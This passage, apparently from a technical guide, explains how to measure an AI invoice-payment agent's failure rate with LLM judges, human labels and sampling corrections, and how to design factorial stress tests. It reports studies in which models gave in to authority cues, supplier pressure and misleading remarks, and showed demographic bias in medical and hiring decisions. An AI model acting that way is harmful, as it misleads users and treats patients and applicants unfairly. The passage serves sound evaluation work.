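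*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) compared these designs on a private dataset of 342,035 cases, in which a conventional classifier was wrong 0.44 percent of the time. With 500 labels, stratified sampling was 2.6 times as efficient as random sampling, risk-weighted sampling 4.2 times, and a combination of the two 6.3 times. Efficiency here is the average squared error of random sampling divided by that of the other design, so a random sample would need roughly 6.3 times as many labels to match the combination.

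Risk weighting works badly when the risk score is poor. On a small breast cancer dataset, it did slightly worse than random sampling until Marsigli and Lopez de Haro added strata. The invoice company would have this problem if it used the agent's confidence as its risk score, because the agent's confidence is above 0.95 on the near-duplicates. If the software sampled them at a tenth of the average rate, the sample would contain no wrong near-duplicate on most days. On the other days, a single one would be weighted so heavily that it added a percentage point to the estimate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which applies importance sampling to very reliable models, limits such extreme weights by mixing in random draws.

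### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The judge's errors distort the results of every design. In a random sample of 1,000 payments, it flags 8 of the 10 wrong ones and 5 percent of the 990 correct ones (49.5). That is 57.5 flagged payments, or 5.75 percent of the sample, and only 8 of them are wrong. A manager who took the flagged rate for the failure rate would think the agent fails almost six times as often as it does.

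The company can work backwards from the flagged rate. Let θ be the true failure rate, f the flagged rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The flags consist of wrong payments that the judge catches and correct payments that it flags by mistake:

f = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp) = θ × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the invoice judge, this is (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0075/0.75, which recovers the true rate of 1 percent. Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and works out confidence intervals. The paper measures the share of correct answers instead of failures, so its sensitivity is specificity in the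 invoice example.

The corrected figure is still uncertain, because another 1,000 payments would produce a different number of flags. The 95 percent margin is

±1.96 × √(f × (1 − f) / n) / (Se + Sp − 1)

which is about ±1.9 points for one day. A week's data, with 7,000 grades, still leaves about ±0.7 points, so an estimate of 1 percent is compatible with anything from 0.3 to 1.7 percent.

That margin holds only if the company knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly. If the specificity were 0.94 instead of 0.95, the judge would flag 6.74 percent of payments and the formula would give a failure rate of 2.3 percent. If it were 0.96, the formula would give a rate below zero. If the company measures both figures by having staff label 500 random payments, the margin on the week's estimate grows to about ±2.7 points.

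### Combining the judge with human labels

The 500 labels are more useful on their own than for correcting the judge. Staff would find about 5 wrong payments among them, which gives an estimated failure rate of 1 percent with a margin of about ±0.9 points. Using the same labels to correct the judge gives a margin three times as wide.

Lee and colleagues found a similar result on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between pairs of chat answers. None of the seven judges they evaluated there gave a corrected estimate more precise than one from human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini gave a more precise estimate than human labels alone. Judges are less likely to improve precision when failures are rare, because a small uncertainty about a judge's false-alarm rate is large compared with a failure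 rate of 1 percent.

*Prediction-powered inference* uses both sources at once. Staff label a random part of the payments that the judge has graded, and the company calculates

estimate = h + λ × (f − f_h)

Here h is the share of the labelled payments that staff found wrong, f_h is the share of those payments that the judge flagged, and f is the share of the other payments that it flagged. The term in brackets shows whether the labelled payments look more or less suspicious than the others, and λ sets how much that difference counts. The original method sets λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, sets it to the value that makes the estimate most precise.

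Suppose staff label 500 of a week's 7,000 graded payments and find 7 wrong, or 1.4 percent. The judge flagged 36 of those 500, or 7.2 percent, but only 5.75 percent of the rest, so the labelled payments are probably a little worse than average and the true rate is probably below 1.4 percent. With λ at 1, the estimate would be 1.4 + 5.75 − 7.2 = −0.05 percent, which is impossible. PPI++ would set λ to about 0.13 for this judge, which gives an estimate of 1.2 percent.

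Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derived the variance of each method. Their formulas give these approximate margins for the invoice judge:

| Method, with 500 human labels and 7,000 judge grades | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | ±2.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±2.0 points |
| Human labels alone | ±0.87 points |
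| PPI++ | ±0.83 points |

PPI++ is the best of the four, but the judge has contributed very little. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth. If staff label m of N graded payments, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and theirs, then

effective number of labels = m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

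For the invoice judge, ρ² is only about 0.10, so the 500 labels are about as informative as 550 would be without the judge. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes each label as informative as about one and a half, and considers a judge not worth using for this purpose below 0.2. The invoice judge's ρ² is low because of its false alarms. If its specificity rose from 0.95 to 0.999 and its sensitivity stayed at 0.80, ρ² would be about 0.71 and the 500 labels would be as informative as nearly 1,500.

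The choice of method also depends on how the labelled cases are chosen. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction formula in large samples, but Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the failure rate differs between the labelled cases and the traffic. The correction formula remains unbiased as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. A labelled set with 48 duplicates added on purpose can therefore help measure the judge, but it can't serve as the random sample in prediction-powered inference. Most versions of that method also assume that earlier results don't affect which cases people label, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), so a company that labels extra payments after a bad day needs a version that allows earlier results to influence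 labelling.

With very few human labels, it may help to accept a little bias in the estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, using the human labels to rule out implausible error rates. A version that treats cases separately according to the judge's confidence had up to about 30 percent lower squared error than the best alternative tested.

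### Comparing two versions of the agent

A company often wants to know whether a new version of its agent is better than the old one. If the judge makes more mistakes on one version than on the other, applying the same correction to both can make the comparison worse.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with one shared set of judge error rates can make the comparison less accurate. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (Se + Sp − 1 was only 0.09), and dividing by a small number magnifies any error. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly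 put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead. An invoice company comparing two versions of its agent should therefore label payments from both and measure the judge's error rates on each.

A judge that agrees closely with people can still make equally good systems look different. Arawjo simulated two equally good systems graded by a biased judge. In one setting with pass-or-fail grades and a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, statistical tests on the raw verdicts found a false difference about 37 percent of the time. A sound test would do so 5 percent of the time. For scores on a scale, the risk was often highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers usually call "almost perfect".

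Fiedler and Arawjo both offer checklists for reporting results from a judge. A report should state whether the figures are raw or corrected, how people chose the cases to label, and how accurate the judge was on each system. It should also give a confidence interval and say which sources of uncertainty it covers. Arawjo adds the judge's exact model version and prompt, and warns against refining the prompt on the same labels later used to correct the judge's grades. Fiedler advises weakening the claim when the judge proves poor, instead of looking for a method that gives a more favourable number.

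### Failures too rare for the sample

Suppose a sample contains no failures of a particular kind. If such failures occur at rate p, the chance that n random payments include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce an empty sample 5 percent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate when n cases contain no failures. After 1,000 payments without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, or 30 failures a day.

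The rule assumes that the grader recognises every failure. The invoice judge misses one in five failures, so even if staff check every flag, the bound rises to 3/(0.8 × 1,000), or about 0.38 percent.

By the same calculation, a rare failure can stay hidden for weeks. If one payment in 10,000 goes to a fraudster, the company needs a sample of about 30,000 payments for a 95 percent chance of including at least one of these. Sampling 1,000 payments a day, it needs about 30 days, and about 30 payments go to fraudsters in that time. For a 95 percent chance that the judge also flags one, the company needs about 38 days, by which time the judge has raised about 1,900 false alarms.

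To measure very rare failures, researchers use test inputs that are more likely to produce them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* searches repeatedly for the kinds of input on which a model fails, concentrates its tests there and reweights the results. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) first samples under conditions that amplify the failures. With the same number of labels, ordinary sampling found no examples of most of the failures the paper studied. But when amplification turned up few of the failures that occur in normal use, the estimates were sometimes far too low, or far too high because one rare failure dominated the result.

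### Reviewing payments that passed

Staff who check only the judge's flags never see the wrong payments it misses. On an average day they would confirm 8 wrong payments out of about 58 flags. If suppliers adopted a new invoice layout and the judge's sensitivity fell from 0.80 to 0.40, they would confirm only 4. The agent would appear to have improved while making as many mistakes as before. Staff therefore need to review some of the payments the judge passed too, as Jones proposed.

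About 942 of the 1,000 graded payments pass, and 2 of those are wrong, so staff reviewing passed payments at random would find about one mistake per 470 reviews. At $3 a review, that is about $1,400 per mistake. If they reviewed 250 and found no mistakes, then by the rule of three, the error rate among passed payments could still be as high as 1.2 percent, nearly six times the actual rate.

Reviewers find misses much faster in the risky groups. Suppose the judge grades all 120 near-duplicates with its usual sensitivity and specificity. It would pass about 78 of them, and nearly 10 of those would be wrong, so staff would find a miss about once in every 8 reviews. The company can do most of its reviews in these groups and review a smaller random sample of all passes to catch mistakes nobody expected. Because the sample is stratified, it then has to weight the results.

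The human reviewers may also be wrong. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn uses LLM judges to grade its search results. When a judge disagreed with an expert's label, the team examined the judge's reasoning and often found that the judge had used evidence in a long profile or job advert that the expert had overlooked. In people search, correcting such labels raised the kappa between the judge and the experts from 0.67 to 0.71. A second person should therefore review a disagreement before the company records it as a failure of either the agent or the judge.

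### Turning a confirmed failure into a permanent test

Suppose a reviewer confirms that invoice 20417-B was a duplicate. Recovering the money fixes only that payment, so the company also guards against similar errors by saving the invoice, the payment records as they stood when the agent processed it, and the correct action, which was to hold the payment. It then runs the agent on this case after every change to the model, prompt or rules.

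Commey describes this as a loop in which developers define what counts as acceptable, test for it, diagnose the failures and fix them. Diagnosis matters because several failures may share a cause. If ten confirmed duplicates all had altered invoice numbers, the company needs one new rule and a few varied tests, not ten nearly identical ones. It should also save some genuine monthly orders that resemble duplicates as tests, because a rule that held every repeat order would pass all the duplicate tests. Commey recommends storing the tests under version control with the prompts, running the same checks on live traffic, and investigating when the two sets of results differ.

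The company cannot estimate its failure rate from saved failures, because it saved only cases that went wrong. A fix also needs testing on similar invoices that the developers have not seen.

### Finding out what changed

If the estimated failure rate rises from 1 to 2 percent, the agent may have become worse. But the judge may have changed instead, or the reference answers it compares outputs with, or the mix of invoices. The company can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time:

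| What may have changed | How to check | Sign that it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Regrade last month's stored payments with today's judge | The same payments get different grades |
| References | Regrade the same payments with the old and new reference answers | The grades depend on which set the judge receives |
| Traffic | Compare failure rates within each kind of invoice | The rates are steady, but risky kinds are more common |
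| System | Run today's agent on last month's invoices, with the old judge and references | The new payments are worse than the stored ones |

For example, if near-duplicates doubled to 240 a day and replaced routine invoices, the overall error rate would rise to about 1.5 percent. Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of last month's traffic would bring the figure back to 1 percent.

Saberidokht's *From weeks to a day* (2026), an account of Airbnb's own evaluation work, shows how large the other effects can be. The company used language models to write reference answers, and about three-quarters of those answers differed when it generated them again from the same inputs. The same judge's scores drifted by about 1 percent between runs on the same data. The team wanted to detect improvements of only 1 to 3 percent, so much of what it saw was noise.

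Airbnb solved this by reusing reference answers and grades when nothing had changed. Its software stores each reference answer with the input and settings that produced it, and each grade with the input, the output, the judge's settings and the measure. If all four are the same in a later run, the software returns the stored grade. This also saved a great deal of grading, because more than half of the outputs from competing versions of a system were word-for-word identical. Any difference in the total now comes from outputs that differ or from a deliberate change to the judge or references.

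Storing grades preserves any mistakes in them. It also hides any unannounced change the provider makes to the judge's model, because the software no longer calls the model for those cases. The company still needs to regrade a fixed set periodically with fresh calls.

Saberidokht adds that separate tests of each component missed faults that appeared only when the components ran together. Airbnb now runs a small set of inputs through the whole system before each release. The team samples these in proportion to traffic, then adds extra inputs in rare languages and of rare types, along with cases from past incidents. This can expose faults such as a preparation step that cuts off a field the model needs. Saberidokht gives no count of faults found and no comparison with the old method, so the account is better evidence of how noisy the measurements were than of how well the solution works.

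A deliberate change to the grading criteria can also look like a change in the system. Le and colleagues found that updates to LinkedIn's written grading policy changed the scores even when the search system stayed the same, and that coworkers lost trust in the scores because of this. The team now numbers each version of the policy so it can attribute such shifts to the policy. In the invoice example, a decision to count replacement invoices as duplicates would immediately raise the failure rate, and the company would need to regrade some older payments under the new criterion to compare the two periods.

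### Grading all the traffic

Cheaper graders can remove the need to sample. *Distillation* trains a small model to imitate the grades of a large one. Le and colleagues distilled a judge based on OpenAI's o3 into a model with 8 billion parameters that costs 92 times less to run and grades tens of millions of search results a day. For job search, the small model's kappa with human experts was 0.72, compared with 0.76 for the large judge and 0.78 between the experts. For people search, the corresponding figures were 0.73, 0.77 and 0.83.

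In one incident, this grader detected that the share of poor matches near the top of the results had risen by 40 percent in a week. The ratio of dismissed jobs to applications, LinkedIn's closest behavioural measure of relevance, had barely changed. This is a single incident reported by the company that built the system, but it shows why a business might grade outputs directly instead of waiting for complaints.

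A small grader can agree closely with its teacher model but less often with human graders. In *How2Everything* (2026), which grades written instructions for everyday tasks, a distilled model agreed with its GPT-5 teacher 90.5 percent of the time but with the majority of human graders only 80.5 percent of the time. Other methods can grade without generating text. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had a language model write its grading logic as short programs, which matched a judge with 13 billion parameters at 47 times its speed. Their system can also pass doubtful cases to a language model. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trains probes on a small model's internal activations, and these perform nearly as well as full LLM judges on reasoning benchmarks.

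For the invoice company, the main obstacle may be the cost of reviewing flagged payments rather than the price of the judge. *How2Everything* puts the cost of grading 7,000 examples with GPT-5 at about $15, so grading 10,000 payments a day might cost around $20, or somewhat more with the supporting documents. But the judge would flag about 575 payments a day, and reviewing them would cost $1,725. Staff would find 80 wrong payments, compared with 8 from the sample.

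If the judge graded every payment before the money moved, those reviews would prevent the 80 mistakes, which would have cost $4,800 even at $60 each. The judge would then be another check on each payment, and the company would still need humans to label a random sample of the payments the judge let through, to measure how many of the remaining 20 mistakes a day were getting past it.

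## How a factorial stress test is designed and analysed

Grading live payments can show how many near-duplicates the agent pays, but not why, because the invoices it pays differ from those it holds in many ways at once, including supplier, amount and email wording. A factorial stress test separates these influences by running the same cases under every combination of a few chosen circumstances, called *factors*.

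### Cases, factors and runs

Testers begin with base cases whose correct answers experts agree on. Without that agreement, testers could see that an answer had changed but not which version was wrong. The invoice company uses 20 duplicates that two accountants independently said the agent should hold.

The testers then choose factors. Most should make no difference to the correct answer, but some should change it:

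| Factor | Change to the case | Should the agent still hold the invoice? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic cue | The supplier's contact has a name common in another ethnic group | Yes |
| Anchoring remark | A clerk's note says "probably the usual monthly order" | Yes |
| Authority | A director's note asks for payment | Yes |
| Time pressure | The supplier demands payment today | Yes |
| Missing data | The earlier delivery record is absent | Yes, and it should ask a person |
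| Failing tool | The search of past payments returns an error | Yes, and it should report the error |
| New delivery | The records show that a second shipment arrived | No, it should pay |

The last row tests for an agent that simply holds every invoice. Mount Sinai researchers found a similar fault when they tested models on medical ethics cases. They changed a well-known dilemma, in which parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child, to say that the parents had already consented. Many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal.

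Crossing two factors with two levels each gives four versions of every case, and each further two-level factor doubles that number. The ChatGPT Health test used 16 versions. Testers run each version several times because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. They also shuffle the order of the runs so that a model update halfway through does not affect only one version.

Each run needs a fresh session and a fresh copy of the company's records. Otherwise the agent might find a payment it made in an earlier run and correctly reject the next version for that reason. Seeing its own earlier answer can also affect how a model responds, which can distort a comparison. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked four models how strongly they would prioritise each of two patients for treatment. They then asked again with one added sentence, such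 as one saying that the second patient was a primary caregiver. In 16 of 32 comparisons, the added sentence had a significantly different effect depending on whether the model could see its first answer. In 11 of the 16, seeing it produced a larger shift towards the second patient. The researchers suggest that asking again with one new fact implies that the fact ought to matter. If a deployed system keeps its earlier answers in view, testers can include the visibility of those answers as a factor.

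### Two factors together

Suppose the company tests two factors on its 20 duplicates: whether the invoice number is altered, and whether the supplier's email presses for payment. The testers record what the agent drafts before the deterministic checks run, because those checks would stop every duplicate with its original number. To keep the arithmetic simple, each version runs once. The agent wrongly approves this many:

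| | No pressure | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 1 of 20 (5%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Altered number | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |

A company that changed one factor at a time would never run the bottom-right version, which combines both factors. It would see that each factor adds 5 points to a base rate of 5 percent and would predict 15 percent for the two together, but the actual rate is 45 percent.

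The *main effect* of a factor is its average effect across the levels of the other factor. Altering the number adds 5 points without pressure and 35 points with it, so its main effect is 20 points. The main effect of pressure is also 20 points. The *interaction* is the difference between the two effects of altering the number, 35 − 5 = 30 points, though some software halves this figure. Reporting only the main effects would be misleading here, because altering the number doesn't add 20 points in either condition.

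Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how often single-factor tests miss such failures in models that answer questions about pictures. They changed the picture in 20 ways, such as blurring it, and the question in 20 ways, such as adding typos, then ran all 400 combinations. Two small Qwen models passed all 40 single changes on some questions, but 26 to 29 percent of these questions failed under at least one combination. One failure in 400 combinations was enough to count, and fewer than 0.6 percent of the individual combinations failed. About 90 percent of the failures recurred when the researchers ran them again, so most were not random.

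Crossing factors also makes better use of each run. All 80 runs in the invoice test help measure both main effects, with 40 runs at each level of each factor. Testing one factor at a time with 40 runs per version would take 120 runs, without testing the two changes together. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* recommends factorial trials for the same reason.

Interactions need more data than main effects, according to *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*. A main effect is the average of two differences, while an interaction is one difference minus the other, so the interaction's margin of error is about twice as wide. The company would need about four times as many cases to measure an interaction as precisely as a main effect, so it should decide in advance which combinations it most wants to measure.

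### Odds ratios and risk ratios

Many studies report odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The *risk* of a wrong approval is the number of wrong approvals divided by all cases. The *odds* are the number of wrong approvals divided by the number of correct decisions. With both factors present, the risk is 9/20, or 45 percent, and the odds are 9/11, or 0.82. With neither, the risk is 1/20 and the odds are 1/19.

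The *risk ratio* is therefore 45/5, or 9, while the *odds ratio* is (9/11)/(1/19), or about 15.5. Both are correct, but reading the odds ratio as "15.5 times as likely" would greatly overstate the effect. The two ratios are close only when errors are rare in both conditions.

Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale. If the agent had approved 4 of the 20 invoices with both factors, the rate would be 20 percent. That is more than the 15 percent predicted by adding the separate effects, but exactly what multiplying them predicts, because each factor alone doubles the risk. The actual rate of 45 percent is well above both predictions. Publishing the four raw rates lets readers check any scale.

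### Comparing within cases

Every cell of the invoice table contains the same 20 invoices, and the analysis should use that fact. With 80 different invoices, the 95 percent margin of error on the 30-point interaction would be about ±30 points, so the true interaction could be close to zero.

When every version uses the same invoices, testers can calculate the interaction for each invoice and average the results. Suppose the agent approves one invoice in all four versions, a second whenever the number is altered, a third whenever the supplier applies pressure, and six more only when both factors are present. The interaction is then 1 for those six invoices and 0 for the other fourteen. The average is still 30 points, but the margin falls to about ±22.

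A hiring audit shows the same idea with a single factor on a much larger scale. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call applicants for an interview. Each pair of applicants had identical qualifications but different names, one common among white Americans and one common among Black Americans. Only pairs with different decisions contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference of 510, out of 24,024 pairs, is a gap of 2.12 points. *McNemar's test* compares the two counts:

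χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 percent level. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white-named applicants, and nine significantly favoured Black-named ones, by up to 3.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.4 mini had no clear gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but only one of the models dates from before 2024. The models were also given little more than each job's title, firm and location, and had to answer in one word, so the audit is weaker evidence about a full hiring product. The researchers crossed race with gender but reported the two gaps separately, so their results don't show whether the combination matters.

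For several factors and repeated runs, analysts often use *mixed-effects logistic regression*. For the invoice test, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂S + β₃AS + uᵢ

where p is the chance of a wrong approval, A is 1 if the number is altered, and S is 1 if the supplier applies pressure. The term uᵢ makes some invoices harder than others, and all runs of the same invoice share it. The interaction is β₃. Ignoring uᵢ, altering the number multiplies the odds by 2.1 without pressure and by 7.4 with it, so e^β₃ is 7.4/2.1, or about 3.5. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.2 to 70, because the estimate depends heavily on the single wrong approval in the top-left version. If there had been none, the odds ratio for altering the number without pressure would have been infinite, and e^β₃ would have fallen to zero.

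### Many runs on few cases

It is tempting to fix such uncertainty with more repeats. Suppose the company runs each of the 20 invoices ten times with both factors present, making 200 runs. If the agent nearly always does the same thing with the same invoice, the extra runs add very little. With J cases, K runs of each, and a correlation ρ between runs of the same case,

effective number of runs = J × K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

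If ρ is 0.8, the 200 runs give about as much information as 24 independent runs. The margin of error on the 45 percent rate is then about ±20 percentage points, but an analyst who treated the runs as independent would report ±7.

High correlations are realistic. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) asked older GPT models to predict quantities such as a stock price or a temperature, 30 times each. In 78 of 108 settings, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave practically the same number every time, even though the researchers had set the randomness fairly high.

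Repeats do help if the company cares only about these 20 invoices. NIST's *New Report* (2026) separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the whole population of similar questions, which has a wider margin of error. It recommends mixed models partly because they show where the variation comes from. A group of LLMs averaged about 83 percent on two sets of test questions. On one set, each LLM tended to get a given question consistently right or wrong, so more cases are useful for that kind of task. On the other, answers to the same question varied more between runs, so more repeats are useful.

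Gao and colleagues had a similar problem, because they drew four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 job adverts. They therefore recalculated their margins by resampling whole adverts instead of single pairs, and the conclusions held.

### Many comparisons

A stress test with eight factors has eight main effects and 28 two-way interactions, or 36 effects in total. If none of them were real and the significance tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95³⁶, or about 84 percent.

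The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 36 would need a p-value below about 0.0014. In the hiring audit, the gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast were no longer significant after this correction was applied across 14 models. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. This suits an early search for weaknesses that the company will test again. A company that has named one combination in advance, such as altered numbers with pressure, can test it at the ordinary significance level.

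### When there are too many combinations

Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations. Testing every combination five times on each of 20 invoices would take 102,400 runs. A *fractional factorial design* uses a carefully chosen subset of the combinations.

*A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment* used 32 of the 64 combinations of six changes to feedback reports. The researchers coded each change as +1 when present and −1 when absent, and set the sixth to the product of the other five. This halves the number of combinations to test but makes some effects impossible to tell apart, a problem called *aliasing*. Here, each main effect shares its estimate with a five-way interaction, and each two-way interaction with a four-way one. The researchers assumed that the higher-order interactions were negligible, which is often reasonable.

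Running a smaller fraction of the combinations requires riskier assumptions. Suppose the invoice company adds a same-day deadline as a third factor but runs only four of the eight combinations, including the deadline only when the other two factors are both present or both absent. If the deadline has no effect, the four rates are still 45, 5, 10 and 10 percent. The runs with a deadline average 25 percent and the others average 10 percent, so the company would wrongly attribute to the deadline a 15-point increase caused by the interaction between the other two factors.

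A design's *resolution* describes this risk. According to *Discrete choice experiments*, main effects in a resolution 3 design can't be distinguished from two-way interactions, as in the deadline example. Resolution 4 separates main effects from two-way interactions, but not the two-way interactions from one another. Resolution 5 separates them all, so a company looking for dangerous pairs of circumstances needs at least resolution 5.

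Some designs lie between these fractions and the full set. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) varied eight parts of a document-search system and could estimate all 28 two-way interactions from 167 configurations. But some combinations had seven configurations and others only one, so the estimates varied in precision.

A *covering array* needs even fewer runs, and includes every combination of values for any two factors (or three, or more) at least once. Six runs are enough to cover every pair of values for ten yes-or-no factors. The approach comes from ordinary software testing. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, and that nearly all involve no more than six.

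A covering array is good at finding failures but cannot identify their causes. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that such methods aim for coverage and do not model how interactions affect behaviour. With one run per pair, a failure could come from either factor, both together, or something else in that run. Covering every pair also guarantees less for language models than for ordinary code, because the same pair may cause a failure on one case but not on another.

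In Wan and Wang's full results, covering arrays of 25 combinations found only 53 to 57 percent of the questions that Qwen failed under at least one of the 400 combinations. Testing the most severe changes first found 65 to 68 percent with the same number of runs, and testing in an order learned from other models' failures found about 80 percent. The invoice company could use its records of past failures to decide which combinations to test first, then run a full factorial test on the two or three factors that look most dangerous.

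### Patients' backgrounds and misleading cues

Some of the largest factorial stress tests have been done in medicine. Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds and the same clinical details. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* puts the total at more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended scans such as CT or MRI more often for patients labelled high-income, and no further testing more often for those labelled low-income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. It also reports that the differences remained after correction for multiple comparisons and had no support in clinical guidelines. According to UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, prompting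 reduced the bias in 67 percent of GPT-4o's cases.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, used a full factorial design that crossed sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, each with two levels, to make 32 versions of 19 cases. Running each version 25 times on three Chinese models gave 45,600 responses. At least one trait significantly changed the ranking of the correct diagnosis in 11 of the 19 cases, though no group consistently fared worse. The clearest pattern was that the models recommended referral to another hospital 4.5 points more often for uninsured patients. Liu and colleagues compared the traits one at a time, so they did not use the main advantage of their design, which is that it can test combinations of traits. An effect confined to uninsured women, for example, would be diluted in both the sex and insurance comparisons.

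Gibson and colleagues examined how circumstances combine in an allocation experiment. They crossed eight personal attributes with two levels of severity and two sizes of clinical gap between the patients, and ran each combination 20 times. The first patient always had an 85 percent chance of successful treatment, and the second had either 82.5 or 78.75 percent. All four models shifted towards the second patient when that patient was a caregiver, a parent or poorer, although the instructions told them to focus on clinical considerations. Sex had no meaningful effect. The shifts were larger when the clinical gap was small, and they disappeared in a trial with a much larger gap. A test that used only clear-cut cases would have missed them, which is a good reason to include close calls among the base cases. However, all the runs were variations on one simple scenario, so they don't show how narrow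 the gap must be for such shifts to appear in medical decisions generally.

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, report much larger effects from a *red-teaming* study, in which testers deliberately search for failures. They tested 15 models on 415 cases. Adding one sentence that invited a common error of judgement, such as deferring to an authority or following a recent case, changed 81.1 percent of answers, while changing the patient's identity altered 24.0 percent.

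These figures are probably much higher than a fixed set of cues would produce on ordinary cases, because doctors had chosen or written the cases to bring out bias, and another model read each original answer before picking the cue most likely to change it. The high rate for misleading remarks still suggests that a company should test them as well as demographic labels, which have received more attention. A company can start with a search like this to choose factors, then run a factorial test on new cases to measure how much the worst cues matter.

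### Wording and justified changes

The wording used to represent a factor can change more than testers intend. Suppose the invoice company represents pressure with the sentence "Your director has approved this, so please pay today." If approvals rise, the cause could be the director's authority, the deadline, the polite request or the email's extra length. Testers can separate authority and urgency into two factors, write several wordings of each, and add a neutral sentence of similar length to the emails without pressure.

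Gibson and colleagues measured the effect of wording by replacing "lower-income background" with "disadvantaged background" and making similar changes to two other attributes. With the new wording, GPT-5 mini switched to the clinically weaker patient nearly every time. All four models shifted further towards a patient from a racial minority when the wording was morally charged. To check that the models were responding to the meaning, the researchers gave the favoured attribute to the first patient instead, and the shift tended to follow it. Adding irrelevant case numbers, stating that there was no new information, or repeating the question produced no significant shift.

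Wording can also reveal the expected result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) repeated classic psychology experiments on models and told some of them to act as an agreeable or disagreeable person. These descriptions shared words with several of the outcomes, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. A model told to be agreeable may only be following its instructions when it agrees with a group. Because models might recognise the experiments, the study also ran each one with and without its name, and with textbook or invented content.

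A changed answer is not always a mistake, because a factor may carry real information. Some of Lou and Sun's hints gave another person's guess, but others gave facts that a forecaster could reasonably use, such as last week's highest share price. Age and sex change the likelihood of many diseases, and Liu and colleagues note that in practice a doctor's list of possible diagnoses can depend on the patient's background. They chose cases in which it should matter little.

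The invoice company has to make the same distinction. "Pay today or we will stop deliveries" is no evidence that an invoice is new, so the agent should still hold the duplicate. "We cancelled the earlier invoice and refunded you" might be true, and if so the payment could be correct. The agent should look for the refund in the bank records, and the testers should decide before the test whether those records contain one.

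## The ChatGPT Health stress test and its replication

The study that prompted Jones's proposal was a factorial stress test of a product in public use. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. From 9 to 11 January, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai gave it 960 prompts, and in February *Nature Medicine* published the results as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The best-known finding was that the tool understated the urgency of 52 percent of emergencies. That figure rests on only two medical scenarios. When other researchers gave the same emergencies to other models, the rate ranged from 17 to 50 percent, depending on how they worded the case and how the models had to answer.

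### Sixty cases in sixteen versions

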